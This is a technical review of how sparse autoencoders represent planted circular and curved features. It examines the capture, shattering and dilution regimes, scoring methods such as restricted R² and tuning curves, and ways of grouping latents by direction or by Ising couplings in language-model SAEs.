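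### Checking whether the features are crowded

Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as the case where the embedding dimensions of all the features add up to more than the dimension of the space. Their table lists one dimension for the segment, two each for the circle and disk, three each for the sphere, Möbius strip, Swiss roll and helix, and four for the torus. These add up to 21, so six variants of each shape give 126. The space has 128 dimensions, so the benchmark narrowly fails their definition, although they present it as a toy model of superposition.

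The true total may be lower still. They call their torus a Clifford torus, which needs four dimensions, but the abbreviated formula beside it begins and ends like the formula for an ordinary doughnut, which needs three. If their torus uses three, the total is 120.

The shapes interfere with one another because they lie at random angles. Projecting a sample onto a circle's plane to read off the circle also captures part of the other three active features. Each of these has an average squared length of 1, and a random plane in 128 dimensions captures 2/128 of it. Together they add interference of about 0.047, compared with 1 for the circle itself.

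However, a linear encoder can remove this interference completely, because the shapes use only 126 axes in a 128-dimensional space. Random axes are almost certain to be linearly independent when they don't outnumber the dimensions, so a single matrix can recover all their coordinates. This magnifies the noise, perhaps a hundredfold in the worst direction, but noise of 10⁻⁵ would still be negligible. An almost perfect solution therefore exists that uses 252 latents, with at most 16 active at once. An SAE with 512 latents and k of at least 16 has enough capacity for this solution. If it still splits the shapes, the reason may be that the overlaps make the solution hard to find in training.

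Features can overlap even when they span few of the available dimensions, so overlap needs its own measure. For straight features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find each direction's largest absolute cosine with any other direction, then average these values. Their 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions score about 0.15, which they estimate is similar to the overlap among a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. By the same measure, 48 random lines in 128 dimensions would score about 0.2, although they span fewer than half the dimensions.

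Dalili and Mahdavi use a stricter measure that also works for subspaces. Their coherence μ is the largest cosine between any direction in one feature's subspace and any direction in another's. Their theorem guarantees that the active features can be identified if there are fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) of them. With four active, μ must be below 1/7. About one in ten pairs of random lines in 128 dimensions exceeds this, so 48 randomly placed shapes are practically certain to break the condition. Recovery may still be possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

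One could easily separate the effects of overlap from those of shape by placing all 48 shapes at right angles to each other and comparing the results with those for random placement. The shapes would fit because they take up 126 dimensions and the space has 128. Michaud and colleagues also assume right angles in their theory. Putting the same shapes into 64 dimensions would then crowd them enough to force overlap.

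### A larger set of 128 features

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half are segments, and the other half cycle through the seven curved types. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) uses a dataset with the same general design, called the Manifold Zoo, and adds a version in which the features' activity is correlated.

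Jerpelea and Ananthram don't list how many features of each dimension they plant, but one of their experiments implies the counts. They train a dictionary made of blocks, which are small groups of directions, with two blocks for every feature: 128 one-dimensional blocks, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional. Halving these gives 64, 19 and 45 features, with 237 embedding dimensions in total. Fel and colleagues' description gives the same total.

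| | Bhalla and colleagues | Fel and colleagues; Jerpelea and Ananthram |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 48 | 128 |
| Straight features | 6 | 64 |
| Total embedding dimensions | 126 (or 120) | 237 |
| Dimensions of the space | 128 | 128 |
| Active features per sample | 4 | 4 |
| Training samples | 2,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Training samples per feature | about 167,000 | about 9,400 |
| Noise | 10⁻⁵ | none (Fel and colleagues) |
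| Correlated version | no | yes (Jerpelea and Ananthram) |

The larger set meets the definition of superposition. The average interference in a circle's plane is the same as before, because it depends on the number of active features and not on the total. But no single matrix can separate all the features, so an encoder has to identify which ones are active. Recovering their contributions is then easy. When Fel and colleagues supplied the correct four subspaces for each sample, an ordinary least-squares fit recovered about 99% of the variance of each feature's contribution.

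The correlated version mainly affects methods that group an SAE's latents by when they fire, which scored lower on it. The two benchmarks are harder to compare because they differ in crowding, the share of straight features, frequency and the amount of data per feature. Any of these could make an SAE do worse on one benchmark than on the other.

### What to report

Others can judge a test of this kind only if its report states:

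- the formula, parameters and both dimensions of every shape, and which variants still differ after rescaling;
- how the experimenter draws positions, and whether any shape has independent coordinates that would split it into simpler features;
- whether the shapes are centred on zero, how large they are, and whether their intensity varies;
- the total of the embedding dimensions next to the dimension of the space, with a measure of overlap such as the largest cosine between subspaces;
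- how often each feature is active, and whether the number of active features is fixed;
- how the experimenter produced any correlation and how strong it is, neither of which Jerpelea and Ananthram specify for their correlated set;
- the noise level and the number of training samples per feature;
- the number of latents and the sparsity setting, next to the numbers that a basis for every shape would need;
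- how many times the experimenter repeated the test, with new random placements of the shapes as well as new training runs.

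## Tell whether a shape has been spanned or split up

An experimenter who has planted a circle knows which plane it lies in and where on it each sample falls, but after training must still find out which latents represent the circle and how they divide it up. Low reconstruction error is consistent with both capture and tiling, as Chang and Krutsylo note in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), so the experimenter has to check which latents fire where on the circle.

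### Three ways to represent a circle

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish capture from two kinds of tiling. An SAE captures a shape when one small group of latents reconstructs every point on it. In their formal definition, the group S has at most as many latents as the shape has embedding dimensions, and for a chosen precision ε,

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the shape, summing over the latents i in S.

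On a circle, the two latents in such a group act as a pair of axes. Their activations rise and fall smoothly as the point moves around the circle, and the same two latents represent every point on it.

In shattering, each latent fires on its own short arc, and the arcs hardly overlap. Bhalla and colleagues compare these latents to place cells in the brain, which each fire when an animal is in one particular spot. The number of latents then depends on the shape's size, not its embedding dimension.

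In dilution, several partly redundant latents fire at each point on the circle. The set changes gradually, so neighbouring points share most of their latents, but no small group accounts for the whole shape. The total number of latents is often about ten times the embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues consider this the worst case for interpretation, because the latents are neither fixed axes nor landmarks.

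Capture with two axes assumes that activations can be negative. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that they can't be in a TopK SAE. The two-latent SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on a lone circle avoided this problem by using its offset, but an SAE adds the same offset for every input, including those without the circle. When there are many shapes, the natural solution for a circle is four latents, one for each half of each axis. This exceeds the limit in the formal definition, but it makes sense to count it as capture because the four latents are still a small, fixed group that spans the plane.

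### When low error guarantees capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem that gives conditions under which low error does imply capture. Suppose a shape lies in a flat subspace V of dimension k. (Here k is the embedding dimension, not the number of active latents in a TopK SAE.) Let μ be the coherence of the dictionary, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its decoder directions. The theorem has three conditions:

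- some group S of exactly k decoder directions spans V;
- μ < 1/(2k − 1);
- the SAE reconstructs every point of the shape with an error of at most λ.

The latents in S then reconstruct every point on their own, with an error of at most a constant times λ.

The proof relies on the idea that two sparse codes must be nearly equal if they reconstruct nearly the same point. If each code has at most k active latents, their difference involves at most 2k directions, and the weighted sum of these directions is close to zero. When the coherence is below the bound, any 2k directions are linearly independent, so the difference must be small. The proof limits the activity outside S to a multiple of λ/(1 − (2k − 1)μ).

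For a circle, k = 2 and the bound is 1/3, so any two directions in the dictionary must be at least 70.5 degrees apart, counting opposite directions as parallel. For a sphere, k = 3, so the bound is 1/5 and the angle is 78.5 degrees. The guarantee weakens well before μ reaches the bound. On the circle, the factor 1/(1 − 3μ) is 1.4 when μ = 0.1 and 10 when μ = 0.3.

These conditions are very restrictive. A plane can't contain three directions that are all more than 70.5 degrees apart, so a dictionary that meets the bound for circles can't tile a circle. The theorem's assumptions therefore already rule out tiling, the alternative it is meant to exclude, and it doesn't establish when training produces a dictionary that meets them.

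The conditions also conflict with non-negative activations. Two non-negative latents at an angle α can explain at most α/360° + 1/4 of the variance of a centred circle, which is 0.50 at right angles and 0.55 at the widest angle the bound allows. Covering the whole circle takes at least three directions in the plane, and some pair of them must have an absolute cosine of at least 1/2, which is above the bound. A centred sphere takes at least four directions, and some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 1/3, which is also above the bound. The theorem suits off-centre shapes better. For example, if the weekday cone in GPT-2 is narrow enough, three directions can surround it, and every point then has positive coordinates.

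The guarantee also doesn't extend to sums of shapes. In the 48-shape benchmark, four active shapes take up about ten dimensions, and for k = 10 the bound on coherence is 1/19, or 0.053. Any set of 512 directions in 128 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.077, so no dictionary of that size could meet the bound.

### The ideal decoder and the trained encoder

The theorem concerns an idealised way of computing activations, in which Bhalla and colleagues keep a trained SAE's dictionary but replace its encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). OMP picks the direction most closely aligned with the input, finds the best coefficient for it, and subtracts the scaled direction from the input. It then picks the direction most closely aligned with what is left, refits the coefficients of all the directions chosen so far, and repeats. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching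 Pursuit* (2012) gives the same bound, 1/(2k − 1), as the condition under which OMP recovers any combination of k directions from noiseless data.

*Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) shows that the bound loosens towards 1/k when the coefficients differ greatly in size. This doesn't help with a whole circle, because the two coefficients are equal halfway between the axes.

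A trained encoder computes all activations in one step and cannot revise them. The resulting loss of accuracy, compared with the best sparse code for each input, is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code every time.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an ordinary SAE encoder can't achieve this in a standard setting. They assume there are more sparse sources than input dimensions, and that any combination of up to K sources can be active, where K is at least two. Before the cut-off, the encoder's outputs all lie in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than the input. In their simplest example, the input has two dimensions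 and there are three sources, at most two of them active. The three outputs for each input form a point, and these points all lie on one plane. Applying a cut-off to each output separately can't move every point to its correct position.

This result doesn't rule out capture on Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark, where a single matrix can recover every coordinate. The cut-off then only has to separate the positive half of each axis from the negative half, so if an SAE fails to capture those shapes, the form of its encoder isn't the cause. No such matrix exists for the more crowded set of 128 features that Fel and colleagues use.

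One can tell a bad dictionary from a bad encoder by keeping the trained decoder and recomputing the activations with OMP. If a small group of latents reconstructs the shape with the new activations but not with the encoder's, the dictionary contains the right directions and the encoder fails to use them.

### Restricted R²

Bhalla and colleagues' main score is restricted R², the share of a shape's variance that a limited number of latents reconstructs. They compute it as follows:

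1. Run all evaluation samples through the SAE and store the activations.
2. For one planted shape, keep only the samples in which it is active, along with its true contribution m to each.
3. Choose the decoder direction that explains the most variance in these contributions. Subtract the part it explains, choose the best direction for the remainder, and continue until there are n directions.
4. Set the activations of all other latents to zero and decode. This gives a partial reconstruction m̂ for each sample.
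5. Compute R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖², where m̄ is the mean of the true contributions.

They repeat this with n from two below the embedding dimension (but at least one) to two above it. A score near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates capture.

The main weakness of this procedure is that step 3 uses only directions, while step 5 uses activations. Suppose four half-axis latents represent a circle perfectly. Step 3 chooses one horizontal and one vertical direction, which together span the plane, so adding the two latents that point the opposite way would not improve the span. Each chosen latent is inactive on half of its axis, so the score is 0.50. Raising n to four doesn't reliably fix this, because the remaining choices are arbitrary. A better rule would choose, at each step, the latent whose actual output most reduces the error.

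Step 3 can also choose a latent that never fires but happens to point in the right direction. Because the activations come from samples with several active shapes, the chosen latents may also respond to the other shapes. This interference lowers the score, and can make it negative, even when the shape hasn't been split up.

### Support size, spread and tuning curves

Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of a shape's points. To exclude very weak activity, Bhalla and colleagues first discard the lowest tenth of each latent's non-zero activations, and they require a latent to fire on at least 30 points. The 10% cut-off suits their data because, when a given shape is active, each of the other 47 is active in only 6.4% of those samples, so a latent that fires for only one other shape stays below the cut-off. But a latent that fires for two other shapes could fire on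 up to 12.5% of those samples and be counted. If some features were much more common than others, their latents could appear in the support of every shape.

Receptive-field spread measures how much of the shape a typical latent covers. For each latent in the support, the calculation starts with the mean distance between pairs of points where it fires. The spread is the median of these means over latents, divided by the mean distance between pairs of points on the whole shape. A value near 0 means that a typical latent fires on a tight cluster, and 1 means that it fires all over the shape.

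The following figures show the scores that four ideal arrangements would get on a circle with no other shapes present. In the diluted arrangement, each latent fires on half the circle, in proportion to the point's projection onto the latent's direction.

| Arrangement | R² with all latents | Latents active at a point | Restricted R², n = 2 | Support size | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture, 4 half-axis latents | 1.00 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.67 |
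| Shattering, 8 latents | 0.95 | 1 | 0.24 | 8 | 0.18 |
| Shattering, 24 latents | 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | undefined |
| Dilution, 24 latents | 1.00 | 12 | 0.15 | 24 | 0.67 |

The R² with all latents is close to 1 in every row, so total reconstruction error can't identify the arrangement. Spread is the same for capture and dilution. Support size distinguishes those two but fails when shattering is fine, because each of 24 latents then fires on only about 4% of the points and none passes the cut-off. An experimenter who reported support size alone could mistake a finely shattered circle for one the SAE had missed.

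A tuning curve, which plots a latent's mean activation against the samples' position on the shape, shows more than any of these averages. A half-axis latent gives the positive half of a cosine wave, which is 180 degrees wide. Shattered latents give narrow bumps side by side, and diluted latents give bumps that overlap heavily. Fel and colleagues plotted such curves for InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that detect curved lines, and found that individual neurons and SAE latents each responded to a narrow range of orientations.

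Some of InceptionV1's neurons respond to two opposite orientations. If a latent fired only on two small patches on opposite sides of a circle, its spread would be about 0.79, higher than a half-axis latent's, even though it would be far more selective. Its tuning curve would clearly show the two peaks.

Tuning curves for a TopK SAE can be misleading if they come from a clean sweep, where the input contains one circle and nothing else. A circle that normally shares 16 active latents with three other shapes can then use all 16, and the extra latents that fire can look like dilution. Drawing the curves from ordinary samples, sorted by position on the circle, avoids this problem but adds some background activity from the other shapes.

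### The sweep from 3 to 25 active latents

Bhalla and colleagues applied these measures to the nine TopK SAEs they had trained on their 48 shapes, with k set to 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 or 25. (From here on, k is again the number of active latents.) They trained the SAEs for ten passes through the data, minimising absolute rather than squared error.

They report that restricted R² peaks near k = 4 and falls on either side, though the fall below the peak is based on a single SAE, at k = 3. They conclude from the support size and spread, averaged over all types of shape, that the SAEs move from shattering to capture to dilution as k rises. At high k, many redundant latents fire on each point and individual latents become less specific.

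The label at the low end is confusing. Bhalla and colleagues describe the latents there as broadly shared, with each shape spread over unrelated groups, but their formal definition of shattering requires nearly the opposite, that each latent has a patch of one shape to itself. The latents are shared because, with three active latents and four active shapes, the SAE has to leave a shape out unless some latent represents parts of two shapes at once.

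The order of the regimes also depends on what they are ordered by. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of the work, orders them by how much the points of a shape have in common. It places dilution between shattering and capture because neighbouring points share some of their latents. The sweep orders the regimes by the number of active latents, which puts capture in the middle.

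Two other experiments on planted shapes found that individual latents recovered the shapes poorly. Fel and colleagues allowed a TopK SAE as many latents for each shape as the shape's embedding dimension. The SAE's mean score was about 0.53, compared with 0.99 for a least-squares fit given the correct subspaces. The SAE could use negative activations, so the half-axis problem doesn't explain its low score, and the result is good evidence of splitting.

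Jerpelea and Ananthram report a mean R² of 0.36 for individual SAE latents, with or without correlation between features. This number is harder to interpret, because a score this low could come from either capture or tiling. Their method matches each feature to the one unit whose firing correlates with it best. If they used a single latent per feature and activations couldn't be negative, even a perfect half-axis dictionary would score only 0.50 on each line, 0.25 on each circle or disk, and about 0.17 on a shape with three equal dimensions, which averages to about 0.35 over their mix of shapes.

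They also count how many units a feature needs to reach an R² of 0.8, but only for dictionaries made of blocks. The same count would be useful for ordinary latents. In the ideal arrangements above, the captured circle needs all four of its latents, and the circle shattered into eight needs seven.

### Four active latents or ten

The peak at k = 4 is hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. An SAE that captured every active shape would need about ten active latents on average, and between 8 and 13 in more than 90% of samples, but with k = 4 it has only one active latent per active shape.

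A limit of one active latent per shape should favour shattering. Fel and colleagues explain that, under an ordinary sparsity limit, representing a shape faithfully takes as many active latents as the shape has dimensions, while approximating one small region of it takes only one. As the limit tightens, the best code shatters each shape, covering it with many latents, one per region. With 512 latents for 48 shapes, there are more than ten for each, and ten evenly spaced latents that fire one at a time are enough to reconstruct a circle with an error of only 3%.

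Capture also predicts a different curve. On a circle with four half-axis latents, restricted R² for n = 2 is 0.41 if only the strongest latent can fire and 0.50 if two can. If the SAEs had learned such groups, the score should have kept rising until k was about 10. It fell instead, so the additional active latents probably didn't complete fixed groups of axes. The score measures how much of a shape's variance a few latents explain, so it can peak at k = 4 even if those latents don't span the shape.

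Another result from the same sweep fits the count of dimensions better. Bhalla and colleagues used a statistical model called an Ising model to group latents by their firing patterns, and the groups matched the planted shapes most cleanly at k of about 8 to 16. This doesn't prove capture either, because they say shattered latents also form clear groups, since those latents exclude one another.

For dictionaries made of blocks, a budget of four active blocks is natural, because a single block can hold a whole shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that raising the budget to six and eight made recovery worse, and that with eight, every feature was split across several blocks. For single latents, the matching budget would be the number of active dimensions.

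To test what the peak depends on, one could train one series of SAEs on data with four active lines per sample and another on data with four active spheres. The lines have 4 active dimensions in total and the spheres have 12. If restricted R² peaks at k = 4 both times, the peak depends on the number of shapes, and we can learn little about capture from it. If the peak for spheres moves to about 12, it depends on the number of dimensions, and the result at k = 4 on mixed shapes needs another explanation. The selection rule should first allow for latents that point in opposite directions, or the spheres will score too low at every k.

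### From observations to a diagnosis

| Observation | What it indicates | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low reconstruction error with all latents | Capture, shattering or dilution | Which latents fire at which points |
| Restricted R² near 1 at the embedding dimension | Capture | Whether activations can be negative or the shape is off-centre; a centred shape and non-negative latents can't give this score |
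| Restricted R² near 0.5 at the embedding dimension, and near 1 once the opposite latents are included | Capture by half-axis latents | Whether tuning curves are about 180 degrees wide on a circle |
| Narrow tuning curves that hardly overlap, with one or very few latents active at each point | Shattering | Whether the 10% cut-off hides some of the latents |
| Overlapping tuning curves, with more latents active at each point than the shape has dimensions | Dilution | Whether the curves come from ordinary samples or from a lone shape with spare latents |
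| The same latents fire for several unrelated shapes | Sharing between shapes | Whether k is smaller than the number of active shapes |
| Support size of zero | Fine shattering, or a shape that the SAE has missed | How well all the latents together reconstruct the shape |
| A small group reconstructs the shape with OMP activations but not with the encoder's | A suitable dictionary with a poor encoder | Whether OMP still succeeds when its coefficients can't be negative |

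## Group the latents that belong to one shape

When an SAE tiles a circle, only the whole set of tiling latents represents the circle. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which plane the circle lies in, so researchers have to find the set from the trained SAE. They can look at the directions the latents point in or the inputs they fire on.

### Clustering by direction

Engels and colleagues group latents by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. In its simplest form, their method has three steps:

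1. Link every pair of latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat each connected set of latents as a cluster.
2. Take one cluster at a time. Run many activation vectors through the SAE, set all latents outside the cluster to zero, and decode. Skip any vector on which no latent in the cluster fires.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the decoded points vary most. Then look for circles and other shapes in the plots, or compute the separability and ε-mixture indices.

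The method relies on tiling, because latents that tile a shape lie in a few dimensions and have close neighbours. Two latents on opposite sides of a centred circle have a cosine of −1, lower than that of two unrelated latents, so they end up in the same cluster only if a chain of neighbours connects them. If n latents are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours have a cosine of cos(360°/n). With a threshold of 0.5, the chain holds for seven or more latents and breaks for five or fewer.

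Engels and colleagues tested the method on two planted circles in a 10-dimensional space. The circles had radius 1 and lay in perpendicular planes, and each point was equally likely to come from either circle. After they trained an SAE with 64 latents, each latent still in use lined up almost exactly with one of the two planes. They then applied spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities where its links are weakest, and asked for two clusters. Each cluster contained exactly the latents of one plane, and decoding the clusters separately recovered both circles almost exactly.

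This test was easy because the planes did not overlap, only one circle was active at a time, and the experimenters supplied the number of clusters. It shows that the procedure can reassemble a tiled circle, but not that it works when several shapes interfere with each other.

### What the clusters contained

Engels and colleagues then applied the method to SAEs trained on two language models. Spectral clustering was too demanding for the larger SAE, so they linked each of its latents to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine below 0.5.

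| | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Mistral 7B, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by hand | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Clear circles | days, months, years of the 20th century | days, months |

In the Mistral circles, a "weekend" representation lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. The weekday cluster remained after moderate changes to the settings. Changing the number of neighbours had little effect, but a very low threshold merged all latents into one cluster and a very high one left each latent on its own.

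The two indices can shorten the search. Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the ε-mixture index. The cluster for days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so inspecting only the top 30 would have found all three. But another way of combining the same indices put months 105th.

Engels and colleagues found only a handful of circles among thousands of clusters. They don't know whether they failed to interpret some clusters, whether most of these features have more than two dimensions, whether the clustering is too weak, or whether few such features exist.

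Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the same two models' decoder directions and divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of dimensions needed to hold at least 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B, which they take as a sign that several latents share a low-dimensional structure. But a cluster with no such structure, in which every pair of latents has the same cosine, would already have a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5. Ten latents spread evenly around a circle would have a ratio of 5. The typical Mistral cluster is therefore much closer to having no shape than to being a circle covered by many latents.

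Clusters of latents carry some information about how a model works. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) used these clusters as a baseline for their method, which divides activation space into subspaces without an SAE. They tested five cases in GPT-2 where earlier research had established what information the model passes along, such as the identity of the previous token. In each case, they replaced the contents of one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, on a scale where 0 means an even spread. Clustered latents scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces and 0.71 for their method.

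### When direction is a poor guide

Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder directions provide little information about which latents share a shape. If an SAE captures a shape with a small, fixed group of latents, those latents may be at right angles. If it tiles the shape, latents on distant parts point in different directions. For example, four half-axis latents that capture a circle have pairwise cosines of 0 or −1, so cosine clustering with any positive threshold would put each in its own cluster and miss the circle.

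The shapes that clustering finds may be unusually easy to cluster. The weekday feature in GPT-2 looks like a cone, so the directions from its tip to the days share a component along the cone's axis. This raises the cosines between them and helps hold the cluster together. The directions from zero to the points on a circle centred there have no such shared component.

Latents can also be grouped by shared subspaces instead of small angles. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) uses k-subspace clustering, which sorts directions into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. This method can group latents from opposite sides of a tiled circle without a chain of neighbours to link them. In a test on a small transformer trained on sequences from five independent hidden processes, a pipeline built on this clustering recovered all five, with a mean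 R² of 0.61 on new data.

Subspace clustering still can't identify a captured circle, because any two lines through zero span a plane. If there are several circles, the directions of their half-axis latents don't show which horizontal axis goes with which vertical one.

Maps of decoder directions give mixed evidence too. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes rich structure in maps of language model latents. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found only shapeless clouds for models trained on single-cell biology, even though the latents formed modules with related biological meanings. It attributes the clouds to nearly perpendicular directions, with a mean cosine of 0.0007. That average is weak evidence by itself, since it could be near zero even if every latent had a few close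 neighbours.

### Measuring direct dependence

Latents that represent the same shape should affect one another's chances of firing, regardless of their directions. *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* reports that some latents in GPT-2 Small fire together in clusters that map out interpretable subspaces, one of which appears to describe position within a URL.

A simple count of how often two latents fire together can mislead, however. A latent that fires on almost every input fires together with everything. Two latents can also be correlated only because each tends to fire with a third. Bhalla and colleagues address both problems with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They turn each activation into an on-off value, with sᵢ = +1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and fit the probability of each on-off pattern:

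p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ), where the second sum runs over all pairs

The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct dependence between latents i and j. If all other latents stay the same, switching latent j on changes the log-odds that latent i fires by 4Jᵢⱼ. The coupling is zero exactly when the two latents are independent given all the others. If latents A and C fire together only because both tend to fire with B, their raw correlation is positive but their coupling is zero. If the common cause is a topic that no latent represents, the model can't correct for it.

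For normally distributed data, the inverse of the covariance matrix would show direct dependence in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues use on-off values because SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative. These values omit how strongly a latent fires, which carries much of the information about position when the latent has a wide tuning curve.

Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every on-off pattern of the latents, and 512 latents have 2⁵¹² patterns. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise a pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each latent from all the others. There are still 130,816 couplings between 512 latents, and about 537 million between the 32,768 latents of an SAE they trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

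### The signs for four latents

The signs of the couplings depend on how the latents divide the shape. The table shows four simple arrangements of latents A, B, C and D, assuming none of them fires when the shape is absent.

| Arrangement | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D | Average sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of a four-dimensional shape: all four fire at every point | + | + | + | + | + | + | +1 |
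| Capture of a circle by half-axes: A right, B up, C left, D down | + | − | + | + | − | + | +0.33 |
| Shattering: each fires on its own quarter of a circle | − | − | − | − | − | − | −1 |
| Dilution: A and B fire on one half of a circle, C and D on the other | + | − | − | − | − | + | −0.33 |

Bhalla and colleagues propose diagnosing the regime from the average sign and the size of the group. An average close to +1 in a group about as large as the embedding dimension indicates capture. In a much larger group, an average close to −1 indicates shattering, and one near zero indicates dilution.

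Their rule for capture assumes that every latent in the group fires at every point. Half-axis latents don't, because the two latents on the same axis never fire together. For a centred shape in d dimensions, the average sign is (2d − 3)/(2d − 1), which is −1 for a line, +0.33 for a circle and +0.6 for a sphere. A captured circle can therefore have the same mixed signs as a diluted one, and a captured line can look like a line shattered into two pieces. Tuning curves distinguish these cases better.

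Negative couplings are also hard to measure when latents fire rarely. The Llama SAE has an average of 64 active latents per token, so a typical latent fires on one token in 512. Two independent latents firing at that rate would fire together about four times in a million tokens. If all the latents were independent and fired equally often, about 12 million of the 537 million pairs would never fire together in those million tokens, just by chance. So finding a finely shattered shape takes far more data than finding latents that often fire together.

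### From couplings to a shape

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by their couplings using Louvain community detection, an algorithm that looks for sets of latents with unusually strong links to each other. They apply it to the absolute values of the couplings, so a negative coupling (exclusion) counts as much as a positive one (cooperation) of the same size. On the 48 planted shapes, they decoded the resulting groups and recovered the form of all eight types. When they allowed too many active latents, single shapes broke up into several groups.

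*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a method that needs less compute on a language model's SAE. It computes the mutual information between the on-off values of each pair of latents, scales it by their entropies, and keeps the top 1% of pairs. It then runs community detection and removes groups with fewer than four latents, which leaves 814 clusters. The score also rises when two latents avoid firing together, but only slightly if both are rare. Two latents that each fire on 1% of samples score 1 if they always fire together and about 0.002 if they never do.

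A group of latents may not represent a single shape, so Bhalla and colleagues run PCA on its activations. They look for a sharp drop in explained variance after the first few components, which would indicate a low-dimensional shape. This check can wrongly reject a shattered circle. If eight latents fire one at a time, their activations vary about equally in seven dimensions, even though the decoded points lie in a plane. Running PCA on the decoded points, as Engels and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

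Random groups make a useful control, because a clustering algorithm returns groups even when there are no shapes to find. Levinson searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for triangles and tetrahedra, on which a point can represent a mixture of three or four states. Thirteen clusters passed the geometric checks, but so did three groups from a random partition with the same group sizes. Levinson then tested whether position on the shape predicted the model's next token better than the best single latent. Five of the thirteen clusters passed this stricter test on at least one type of sample, and none of the three random groups did.

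A group can also have negative couplings and few dimensions without being a curve. Huang and Hahn trained a small network to store two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network stored the groups in two orthogonal subspaces of about five dimensions each. An SAE with one latent per feature would therefore produce two groups that look like shattered shapes, although the planted features are separate directions with nothing between them.

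The order of the points can help show whether latents belong to one shape. Apollo Research points out that the weekday circle is interesting because the days lie on it in order, not because their directions are similar. A continuous shape is more plausible than a set of exclusive categories if values with similar meanings are neighbours and intermediate values fall between them, as "weekend" does in Mistral 7B.

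### Comparing five measures

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to measure whether two latents belong together: cosine similarity, the probability that one fires given that the other does, the correlation of their activation strengths, pointwise mutual information (which compares how often they fire together with what chance would predict), and Ising couplings. They tested these on the top three latents for each of three known shapes in Llama-3.1-8B, which represent colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional firing probability separated the three shapes most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths did not separate them.

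Nine latents make only 36 pairs, nine of them within a shape, which is little evidence for ranking methods that have to sort tens of thousands of latents. The choice of latents may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues chose these nine by the rule they use for restricted R², they favoured latents that point in different directions, which would partly explain the low cosines within each shape.

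The success of conditional firing probability also suggests that these latents often fire together, since the measure would be near zero for a perfectly shattered shape. The comparison therefore doesn't test the case where Ising couplings should have their greatest advantage. Planted data would allow a much larger comparison, with known groups for hundreds of latents and separate results for each regime.

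On the full Llama SAE, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a shape its authors hadn't looked for, which encodes uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of recovery unreliable and treat it as a workaround. Diluted latents don't form clear communities, and Bhalla and colleagues place current language model SAEs in the dilution regime.

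### When separate features fire together

All methods based on firing patterns have difficulty separating features that often occur together. If month and temperature often occur together, for example, a method may merge their latents. The 48-shape benchmark can't reveal this failure because its features are active almost independently.

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested grouping on their 128 planted features. They trained one SAE on data with independent features and another on data with correlated features, then grouped each SAE's latents once with ValuePCA and once with partial correlation. Partial correlation measures the association that remains between two latents after accounting for the others. The scores are the mean share of a planted feature's variance that its best-matching unit recovers.

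| Unit | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single latent | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Group from ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Group from partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Grouping latents by ValuePCA or by partial correlation helped considerably when features were independent. With correlated features, ValuePCA lost about four fifths of its advantage over single latents, while partial correlation lost about a fifth. Jerpelea and Ananthram attribute the losses to the methods merging features that fire together. A dictionary made of blocks, which needs no grouping after training, scored the same on both datasets.

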